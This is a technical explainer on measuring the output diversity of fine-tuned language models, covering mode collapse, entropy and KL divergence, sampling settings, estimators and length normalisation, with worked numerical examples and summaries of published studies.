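# Measuring the diversity of generated text: normalised entropy and the detection of mode collapse in fine-tuned language models

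## What it means for a fine-tuned model to collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's output concentrates on part of the range that its developers want. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that output only some of the modes, or peaks, of a distribution with many. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that total collapse was rare in GANs but partial collapse was common, for instance a run of pictures showing one dog from different angles.

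In language models, mode collapse usually comes up after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a general text predictor follow instructions or write in a particular style. A fine-tuned model can write good stories that are all nearly the same. Researchers look for this with measures of diversity such as normalised entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the model's text is per token. A low value shows that the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs, which is a fault only if the output should have been more varied.

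### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, including the marker that ends it, gives the probability of the text:

$$\pi(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

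with the prompt fixed throughout. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, followed by a certain end marker, has probability 0.4. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set the individual tokens aside and treat the model π as a distribution over complete sequences. That is the convenient view for diversity, which concerns the texts that come out. To sample a text, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the end marker appears. Two runs on one prompt can therefore give different texts.

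Fine-tuning starts from a base model *a* and changes its probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a set of example responses more likely. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses responses that the model itself generates, scores each one with a reward function, and makes high-scoring texts more likely. RL usually also subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the model's divergence from the base model, so a large β keeps the model close to the base model. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work drops the penalty. Korbak and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because, if one text has the highest reward, the best possible model under reward alone produces only that text, even when the reward function is perfect and training has explored every text.

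The target *p* is the distribution over texts that fine-tuning should reach. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) separates defining a target from approximating it. Some developers write the target as a formula, while others leave it implicit in a set of examples or in a reward combined with a penalty.

For text, a mode is a distinct kind of output that has noticeable probability under the target. What counts as a kind depends on the task. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, mentions a model whose stories all end in a wedding party. The wording of those stories may vary a great deal, but the other endings are still missing.

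### Four good answers

Suppose a prompt has exactly four good answers, A to D, all equally good. The people whose answers define the target give them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A fine-tuned model gives them with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

Entropy measures how spread out each distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\log \pi(x).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If K options are equally likely, the entropy is log K, so $\exp(H)$ can serve as an effective number of options. The target has entropy 1.28 nats and an effective number of 3.6. The model has 0.17 nats and an effective number of 1.2. Ten samples from the target contain 3.5 different answers on average, and ten from the model contain 1.3. (With real texts the sum runs over far too many sequences to write out, so researchers estimate it from samples.)

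Entropy takes no account of which answers hold the probability. If the model put its 0.97 on D, the rarest answer under the target, its entropy would still be 0.17 nats. Comparing the model with its target takes a second kind of quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}.$$

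The left-hand one is forward KL. It averages over texts from the target, so it is large when the model gives little probability to texts that are likely under the target. The right-hand one, reverse KL, averages over the model's own texts and is large when the model produces texts that are unlikely under the target. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical. Their values for the four answers are as follows.

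| Answer | Target | Model | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.97 | −0.354 | 0.859 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.020 | −0.034 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.599 | −0.030 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.77 |

Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from the excess probability on A, and the lost answers contribute little because each has a weight of only 0.01. In forward KL, only the lost answers contribute positive terms. The gap between the two measures widens as the collapse deepens. If B, C and D fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 each, forward KL rises from 1.50 to 4.25, while reverse KL rises from 0.77 to 0.91 and can never exceed 0.92. Reverse KL can therefore stay modest even when the model has almost completely lost three of the four good answers. Another weakness of reverse KL is that it is infinite whenever the model gives some probability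 to a text that the target excludes. Dymetman points out that ordinary language models always do this when the target rules out wrong answers completely.

The two directions also correspond to the two kinds of training. SFT lowers the average negative log-probability of its examples, which equals the forward KL from their distribution plus a constant. Korbak and colleagues show that RL with a KL penalty lowers the reverse KL to a target determined by the reward, the base model and β. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that RL uses reverse KL for a practical reason, since it requires only samples from the model, while forward KL requires samples from the target, which an RL run does not have.

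The training objective is weak evidence about collapse, so the finished model needs measuring. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes forward KL as "mode covering" and reverse KL as mode seeking, which might suggest that RL collapses models and SFT does not. But it also describes a case in which SFT takes probability away from what the base model already knew, while RL leaves that knowledge intact. Go and colleagues observe that both divergences have the same minimum, the target itself, if the model can represent it. The choice of direction matters when the model cannot represent the target, or when one direction makes the minimum easier for training to find. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, GANs trained on approximations of forward KL also dropped modes.

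Scoring a model's answers one at a time does not detect collapse. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a good answer and 0 to a bad one, and all four answers are good. The expected score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1 under the target and 0.97 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1 under the collapsed model, and grading more samples makes no difference. Dymetman bases an account of RL on this equality. When a verifier marks outputs only as right or wrong, a model that always repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward as a model that keeps the base model's whole spread of correct answers, so reward alone does not favour keeping the spread. Dymetman connects this with a pattern that several groups have reported in reasoning models, where accuracy on a single attempt rises while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds falls, sometimes below the base model's.

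Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that a collapsed model's outputs are good on whatever a per-output metric measures, so the collapse appears only in properties of the whole set. The argument is conceptual, but Bajaj cites one deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Three findings under one name

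Researchers use "mode collapse" for less diversity than the target, for less diversity than the base model, and for repetitive output as such. ("Model collapse", one letter longer, is a separate problem. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses it for the error that builds up when each new model trains on the output of the last.)

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the probability that two independent samples from the model for one prompt coincide by the same probability for its target. They call a ratio above 1 mode collapse and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion, meaning that the model is more diverse than its target. In the four-answer example, the probability is 0.94 for the model and 0.30 for the target, a ratio of 3.1. A model that gave each answer with probability 0.25 would have a ratio of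 0.83, so it would be slightly over-dispersed even though every answer it gave was good.

Over-dispersion occurs in practice. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on programming problems. They used accepted human solutions as the target and compared programs by structural similarity instead of exact matches. Before any further fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models were clearly too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

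Collapse is best judged by comparing the model with its target, but the ratio alone is not enough. A model that reversed the target's probabilities, giving A 0.1 and D 0.4, would have a ratio of exactly 1 while fitting badly. From here on, mode collapse means that the model concentrates on part of its target and has nearly or wholly lost other modes. On this definition, narrowness is not a fault if the target is also narrow. Korbak and colleagues argue against the view that only the single best output matters in translation or summarisation, which would make the target there always narrow. They say that a full distribution preserves a measure of the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often a poor one.

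A comparison with the base model supports a weaker claim, that the model lost diversity after post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on the website gwern.net, defines collapse this way, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measures it this way. In the 2026 paper, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes wrote stories opening with "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled each story for eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The labels grew more varied with model size among the base models but less varied among the instruction-tuned versions.

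That is a real loss of variety, but diversity can also drop from the base model's level purely because the model has improved. Suppose a base model gives the four good answers half their target probabilities (0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05) and spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over ten wrong answers. Its entropy is 2.48 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of 12. If fine-tuning removes the wrong answers and keeps the good ones in the same proportions, the model matches the target exactly, and its effective number falls from 12 to 3.6.

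The same training run can count as a success or a collapse, depending on the target. Springer and colleagues found that the more closely a model fitted its instruction data, the less diverse its output became, and that adding examples made the narrowing worse. Skobelev and colleagues found that adding examples corrected the narrowing, and that beyond roughly 3,000 survey responses, every combination of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of the human level. The results are compatible because in both cases more data moved the models towards the distribution of that data. The survey answers were varied, while the instruction data, by Springer and colleagues' account, covered a narrow range of content. Springer and colleagues' models succeeded if the target is the instruction data, but they collapsed relative to the target the researchers want, which combines the base model's breadth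 of subject matter with the tuned model's way of answering.

Saying that a model repeats itself is the weakest of the three claims, because it involves no comparison. A model that gives the same answer all fifty times it is asked for the capital of France may be correct every time. Repetition within a text also differs from sameness across texts. A model can loop on a new sentence in every sample, while a badly collapsed model can produce the same polished story each time without repeating a phrase within it. Looping is also not characteristic of fine-tuned models. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports ten continuations of a story by davinci, an early GPT-3 model without instruction tuning, at a setting that makes sampling less random than usual. Three of the ten ended up repeating the same few sentences.

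## Choosing the comparison and drawing the samples

A researcher has to choose what to compare the model with and how to sample its texts before computing any metric, because no metric can correct a bad choice.

### The reference

The base model is often the easiest reference, because anyone who has its weights can draw as many samples as they like. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses it for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training. Other researchers compare one stage with the stage before it. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and examines what changes after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model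 trained on human preferences. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures the change at each stage. Such comparisons can show which stages reduced diversity, but some of the lost diversity may have been errors.

An explicit target, such as the base model's probabilities reweighted by a reward, assigns a value to any text, so a researcher can check whether the model gives too little probability to a particular text even if that text never appears in a sample.

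Human data is the natural reference when the model should reproduce the variety of what people write, but it has to include several answers to the same prompt. Skobelev and colleagues could measure human diversity on surveys and programming problems because many people had answered each question. If a dataset pairs each story prompt with one human story, researchers can't tell how varied the human stories for that prompt would have been. They can only compare the human texts and the model's texts after pooling each set across all prompts, which measures a different quantity.

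### Within one prompt and across prompts

Kirk and colleagues define both quantities. Let $O_i$ be the set of K texts that a model produces for prompt i, and let D be any measure of the diversity of a set. Then

$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D\big(\{o_1, \dots, o_N\}\big),$$

where $o_i$ is one text taken from each $O_i$. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Take 100 equally likely prompts. Model 1 has a single fixed answer to each prompt, different every time. Model 2 ignores the prompt and picks at random from the same ten answers. Within a prompt, model 1 has an effective number of 1 and model 2 has 10. Across prompts, model 1 has 100 and model 2 still has 10.

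For entropy there is an exact relation, with X for the prompt and Y for the text:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y).$$

The entropy of the pooled texts is the average entropy within a prompt plus the mutual information between prompt and text, which measures how much the text depends on the prompt. Pooled diversity can therefore fall because each prompt gets fewer kinds of answer, or because different prompts get more similar answers.

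Kirk and colleagues tested models that summarise Reddit posts, drawing 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model was far less diverse than the SFT model within a prompt, measured by a count of distinct word sequences and by difference in meaning. Across prompts the gap was much smaller. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts. They take the small across-prompt gap as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. That may be right, but by the relation above a large drop within prompts can lower the pooled figure by itself. The relation applies here only by analogy, because their measures are not entropies. When they used a reward model to select the best of 16 SFT summaries, across-prompt diversity was about as high as SFT's or higher on the first two measures, so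 the reward model alone does not explain the drop.

### Temperature and top-p

Sampling programs usually alter the model's probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature, written τ here, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi_\tau(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u} \pi(u \mid x_{<t})^{1/\tau}}.$$

A sampling temperature of τ = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. With τ = 0.6, the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (0.61, 0.26, 0.13), and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.92 nats without any training. A researcher who samples the base model at τ = 1 and the fine-tuned model at τ = 0.6 will therefore find a loss of diversity even if the two models are identical.

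Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. It can therefore remove rare tokens completely, whereas a temperature below 1 only makes them rarer. Suppose a model exactly matches the target in the four-answer example, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each answer is a single token. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the probability of D from 0.1 to 0.049. The other three answers now total 0.951, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes D, and the model appears to have lost a mode even though it matches the target.

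The models being compared therefore need the same sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for all their models, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. Using the same settings removes the false difference between identical models, but it can also hide a real one. With those settings, neither the perfect model nor a model that gives D a probability of one in a thousand produces D. For diagnosing collapse, τ = 1 without top-p is better, because the samples then come from the distribution that training produced. Samples at the deployment settings instead show how much variety there is in the texts users receive.

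### Raising the temperature afterwards

Raising the temperature does not reliably restore the diversity that a low temperature removes. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measured precision, the share of the model's texts that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model's texts cover. Lowering the temperature generally raised precision and reduced recall. Raising it did little to improve recall on stories and competition programming, and recall then began to fall. On an artificial multiplication task, recall rose at first, then declined and eventually reached zero.

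This is because a model gives a little probability to each of a very large number of wrong tokens, and a high temperature raises all of those probabilities. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.969 and B, C and D 0.01 each, and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 10,000 wrong tokens. Temperature then has the following effect.

| Temperature | A | B, C and D, each | All wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
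| 1 | 96.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 3.5% | 16% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.2% | 71% |

The neglected answers gain probability at first, then lose it to the wrong ones. In a long text, the model risks a wrong choice at every token. Verine and colleagues estimated how many tokens are plausible at a typical point by counting the fewest that together hold 90% of a strong model's probability. These made up 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.9% for stories.

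Their remedy is to train for recall. For Olmo-1B, a small model fine-tuned on stories, one of their loss functions raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 and left precision almost unchanged (81.3 against 81.4). Their results on code are harder to interpret because they define recall there as the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct minus the chance that a single attempt is correct. Recall therefore rises if single attempts get worse while the chance of success within 100 attempts stays the same. On simple Python problems, another of their losses raised Olmo-1B's recall from 36.6 to 46.1, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 42.0% to 30.1%. The chance of success within 100 attempts, which is the sum of the two figures, fell slightly from 78.6% to 76.2%.

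Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues for the claim that temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. Verine and colleagues did not directly test this claim. They measured coverage of a reference distribution and did not try to bring a fine-tuned model back to its base model's level. Their work does support the view that higher entropy from raising the temperature is poor evidence of recovered modes.

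### How many samples

If a mode has probability m, then K independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-m)^K$.

| Probability of the mode | K = 10 | K = 16 | K = 50 | K = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 35% | 19% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 44% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 85% | 61% | 13% |

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both use K = 16 samples, which is enough to estimate the average difference between two texts but too few to show that a mode is missing. If the target has twenty equally likely modes, 16 samples from a perfect model miss about nine of them on average. The fair comparison is therefore with 16 samples from the target, which miss just as many on average. If a kind of text is absent from 16 samples, its probability could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). With 50 samples, that limit falls to about 6%. It takes 59 samples to have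 a 95% chance of seeing a mode whose probability is 5%.

Pooling samples across prompts helps when the same mode can occur under every prompt. Sad endings can occur in stories on any subject, so 16 stories for each of 500 prompts give 8,000 chances to find one. Pooling does not help with a mode that can occur under only one prompt, such as a way of solving one programming problem.

Those 8,000 stories are also not 8,000 independent pieces of evidence. As Skobelev and colleagues note, two responses are independent only given the prompt. Some prompts invite many answers and others few, and a confidence interval has to allow for which prompts happened to be in the test. Suppose the diversity scores of 50 prompts vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 because the prompts differ, plus 0.04 from chance in which texts came out. The standard error of the average is

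$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2 + 0.04^2}{50}} \approx 0.015.$$

Drawing more texts per prompt shrinks only the 0.04 that comes from sampling texts. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. If it resamples the texts but keeps the prompts fixed, it puts the uncertainty at only about 0.006, and the interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling the prompts as well captures both kinds of variation.

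Resampling texts lowers measured diversity, because the same text can be drawn twice and the copies have no distance between them. With 16 texts, the average pairwise distance falls by about 6%. When the metric is an average of per-prompt scores, it is simpler to resample whole prompts with their texts intact, since each score already includes the chance variation in its texts. A researcher comparing two models should give both the same prompts and resample the differences between their scores. The error bars that Kirk and colleagues draw for within-prompt diversity show the standard deviation across posts, which with 500 posts is about 22 times the standard error of the average.

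### Templates, length limits and reasoning

Instruction-tuned models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models usually receive plain text. A comparison of the two therefore changes the format as well as the weights, and the format matters a good deal. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between responses doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. (Their entropy scores for recommendations are less reliable. The stated formula divides entropy by its maximum, so it cannot give more than 1, yet some scores exceed 4.)

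"User" and "assistant" labels without special markers also reduced diversity, though less than the full template did. With the template, next-token entropy was lower over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature added less variety than with the bare instruction.

Removing the chat template makes the output more varied but can make it less accurate. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then removed the template at test time. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24%, although it rose on one programming test. A second copy, fine-tuned without any template, reached 44% on the mathematics problems and still wrote more varied stories than the templated model. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss came from the mismatch between training and testing. A sensible protocol is to test the fine-tuned model in its own template,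 as people use it, and then run it and the comparison model on the same bare prompts to see how much of the gap in diversity remains.

The length limit should be the same for every model and high enough for nearly all texts to finish, and the researcher should report how many did not. If the program stops every story after 200 tokens, two stories with different endings can look alike, and the researcher will miss that a model ends every story with a wedding. Lengths will still differ under a high limit, and Kirk and colleagues warn that RLHF models tend to write longer texts and that most diversity metrics change with length.

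Reasoning models write out their working before the answer. Two samples can reach the same answer through different working, so scoring the whole output can hide a collapse in the answers. Scoring only the answers avoids this but ignores variety in the working. Karouzos and colleagues remove the working before computing any metric, so their results concern final answers only.

Preventing the model from reasoning can change its answers, so it is not equivalent to removing the working after generation. Karouzos and colleagues also tried suppressing reasoning and conclude that it does not recover diversity on any task. Their per-task results fit that conclusion on most tasks, but not on summarisation. For Reddit posts, the average distance in meaning between the final reasoning model's summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. Some of that variety may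 just come from worse summaries, because suppressing reasoning also sharply reduced summary quality on news articles.

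## Calculating normalised entropy

Normalised entropy is sequence entropy divided by length. There are two common ways to estimate the entropy and two ways to divide by length, and papers do not always make clear which they used.

### Sequence entropy

The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log \pi(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

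Sequence entropy is the average of this quantity over texts sampled from the model. Suppose the model has already written the prefix $x_{<t}$. The next token is still random, and the average of its negative log-probability is the next-token entropy at that prefix:

$$h(x_{<t}) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Averaging over the prefixes that the model itself produces gives the chain rule for entropy:

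$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(x_{<t})\right].$$

A model might give a fixed two-token answer half the time and otherwise a 20-token answer whose last 19 tokens are each a fair choice between two words. (These lengths exclude the end marker, which is certain whenever it comes.) Bits, which use base-2 logarithms, make the arithmetic easiest; one bit is 0.69 nats. The first token determines whether the answer is short or long, which contributes 1 bit. The short answer involves no further choices, while the long one adds 19 bits but occurs only half the time. The sequence entropy is therefore 1 + 19/2 = 10.5 bits, equivalent to about 1,450 equally likely texts, although the model can write 524,289 different ones.

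The average must be over texts the model generates. Averaging −log π(x) over human texts instead gives the cross-entropy, whose exponential is the perplexity that language-modelling papers report. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts those texts. In the four-answer example, the collapsed model's effective number of answers is 1.2, but its perplexity on answers from the target is 16 because it gives so little probability to B, C and D. Using perplexity as a measure of diversity would therefore make the collapsed model look varied.

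### Two estimates from the same samples

Both estimates start from M texts that the model writes for one prompt. The log-probability estimate adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each text and averages over the texts:

$$\hat H_{\text{log}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log \pi\big(x^{(m)}\big).$$

The next-token estimate uses the model's full list of probabilities at every position in the same texts. It computes the entropy of each list, adds these entropies along the text and averages over the texts:

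$$\hat H_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} h\big(x^{(m)}_{<t}\big).$$

Both estimates are correct on average, but the log-probability estimate depends more on chance because it varies with the token sampled at each step. The next-token estimate replaces each step's result with its exact average, so chance affects it only through the prefixes.

The log-probability estimate is least reliable for short answers from a badly collapsed model. The collapsed four-answer model, for example, has an entropy of 0.17 nats. If each answer is a single token, a sample of A contributes 0.03 to the estimate, and a sample of B, C or D contributes 4.61. There is a 61% chance that 16 samples are all A, in which case the estimate is 0.03. A single B among the 16 raises it to 0.32. The next-token estimate is 0.17 however many samples are drawn.

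Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, studied the same choice for KL divergence. Their improved estimator computes the exact KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled text. They compared a GPT-2 model of film reviews with a version tuned for positive sentiment, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. Both estimators gave a KL divergence of 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-probability estimator and 0.11 for the exact one, so the exact one needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The result also applies to entropy because, for texts of a fixed length, entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the model to a uniform distribution over token sequences.

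The exact version can have the higher variance, although Amini and colleagues also state as a theorem that it never does. Suppose a model writes four equally likely two-token texts, one beginning with "Yes" and three with "No". Every text has probability 1/4, so the log-probability estimate is log 4 = 1.39 nats for every sample. The next-token estimate is 0.56 for the "Yes" text, whose second token is certain, and 1.66 for each "No" text. Its average is correct, but it varies from sample to sample. The same example contradicts the theorem for KL, because of the relation with the uniform distribution. Such cases depend on early and late choices balancing closely, so the next-token estimate is still the better default.

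Calculating entropy from all the next-token probabilities usually adds little computation because, as Amini and colleagues point out, the model has to compute them anyway in order to sample. Storing those probabilities for long texts takes a lot of memory, but a program can compute the entropy at each step and keep only that number.

The choice between exact entropies and log-probabilities matters less for long texts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) prove in *LLM Probability Concentration* that the difference between the two estimates for a single text, divided by its length, shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Each token's surprise differs from the next-token entropy, but these differences are uncorrelated across steps, so they tend to cancel. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the remaining variation was small after roughly 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore use exact entropies for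 short texts and log-probabilities for long ones, and suggest switching between 20 and 50 tokens.

The proof concerns one text at a time, so one long text is not enough to estimate the model's entropy. In the example with short and long answers, a single long answer gives 20 bits and a short one gives 1 bit, and neither is close to 10.5 bits.

Yang and colleagues also warn that averaging −log π over sampled tokens systematically underestimates entropy, because a small sample misses rare outputs. They cite a test in which the estimate rose as the number of samples went from 4 to 64. The warning seems to conflict with the mathematics, since the expected value of this average is the same for any number of samples. They also use what is in effect the same average for long texts. The rise in that one test could come from skew like that in the four-answer example, where small samples usually give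 too low a value and occasionally one that is much too high. The bias they describe does affect a different method, which counts how often each distinct text appears and computes entropy from those frequencies. With 16 samples, that method's estimate cannot exceed log 16 ≈ 2.8 nats.

Sampling and scoring also have to use the same probabilities. If a program samples the collapsed model with top-p at 0.9, it always gets A. Scoring A with the unmodified probabilities gives 0.03 nats, but the model's entropy is 0.17 nats and the truncated distribution's is 0.

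### Dividing by length

Sequence entropy grows with length, because every uncertain token adds to it. Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths comparable, but there are two ways to do it. The pooled figure divides the expected entropy by the expected length. The per-text average divides each text's entropy by that text's own length and then averages the ratios. With S for the summed next-token entropy along a text and T for its length:

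$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}, \qquad \text{per-text average} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S}{T}\right].$$

The two agree when all texts have the same length. Otherwise the pooled figure gives long texts more weight, in proportion to their length.

In the running example, the short answer has 1 bit over 2 tokens, a ratio of 0.5, and the long answer has 20 bits over 20 tokens, a ratio of 1. The per-text average is 0.75. Dividing the mean of 10.5 bits by the mean length of 11 tokens gives a pooled figure of 0.95. Now suppose fine-tuning adds the same ten-token introduction to every answer.

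| Version of the model | Sequence entropy (bits) | Mean length | Pooled (bits per token) | Per-text average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 10.5 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| End marker counted as a token | 10.5 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Ten fixed tokens added | 10.5 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Short answer lost | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The fixed introduction cuts both figures by about half, although the model can still write the same number of texts, with the same probabilities. Chat models often open with a stock phrase and close with an offer of further help, so this padding can account for some of their low entropy per token.

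The last row is more worrying for anyone looking for mode collapse. The model has lost an answer that used to have half the probability, yet the pooled figure is unchanged to two decimal places, and both the per-text average and the sequence entropy have risen. The lost answer was a single text, while the surviving mode contains half a million. Entropy is calculated over individual texts, so it can't reveal the loss of a mode with little internal variety.

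The pooled figure is easier to interpret than the per-text average, because multiplying it by the mean length gives the sequence entropy. In the example, multiplying the per-text average by the mean length gives 8.25 bits, which doesn't correspond to any particular quantity. Reporting the sequence entropy and mean length alongside the normalised figure lets readers spot padding. Papers should also state whether they count the end marker.

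### Entropy per token as a number of choices

The exponential of entropy per token is an effective number of choices at each step. A model with 0.69 nats (1 bit) per token is as unpredictable as one that always picks between two equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues call this number the branching factor, because writing a text resembles following a path through a branching tree. For a tree of uniform depth N with B branches at every step, there are $B^N$ complete paths. Setting that equal to the effective number of texts gives

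$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(\pi)}{N}\right).$$

This definition treats all texts as the same length by padding shorter ones with end markers. The estimator that produces their results instead divides each text's entropy by its own length before averaging. They then average the branching factor over prompts, which gives extra weight to open-ended ones. For two prompts with entropies of 0 and 2 nats per token, the mean branching factor is 4.2, while the exponential of the mean entropy is 2.7.

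Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. "Aligned" here covers instruction tuning and RLHF. They tested the models on multiple-choice exam questions, writing that had to avoid certain words, news articles, stories based on human-written plots, and continuations of random strings. They drew 50 samples per prompt with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

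The aligned models' branching factor was usually lower by a factor of two to five, a difference of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The gap was largest at the start of a text, where it could reach a factor of ten, for instance from 12 to 1.2. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

Some of that gap may come from the measurement. The researchers gave the aligned models their official chat templates, and Yun and colleagues found that templates reduce variety on their own. Top-p also shrinks low entropies disproportionately. When the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p at 0.9 removes every other token, so the entropy at that step becomes zero. This happens more often in aligned models than in base models.

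Sampling settings and tasks can also hide the gap between a base model and its tuned version. On science and mathematics exam questions, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its instruction-tuned version had 1.28. A narrow task and a low temperature leave even the base model few choices, so this small difference is weak evidence of how the two models would differ when writing stories.

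The branching factor also tends to fall as a text goes on, in both base and aligned models. To test why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again, so the decline seems to come from a model conditioning on its own text and not from alignment in particular. As a result, a model that writes longer texts will tend to have lower entropy per token than one that writes shorter texts, even if the two are equally unpredictable at every position. Comparing them over the same positions, such as the first 100 tokens, avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues did this for reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of working. Their branching factor was below that of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama models at every length tested,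 so length alone did not explain the difference.

A further experiment tracked the branching factor on the story task through training. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common RL algorithm, lowered it further to 2.17. Part of each drop could be due to the removal of bad continuations.

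### Evenness

Some papers use "normalised entropy" for evenness, which is entropy divided by its maximum instead of by length. For K categories the maximum is log K, so

$$E = \frac{H}{\log K}.$$

In the four-answer example, evenness is 0.92 for the target and 0.12 for the collapsed model. Evenness cannot exceed 1, but a value below 1 could be either quantity.

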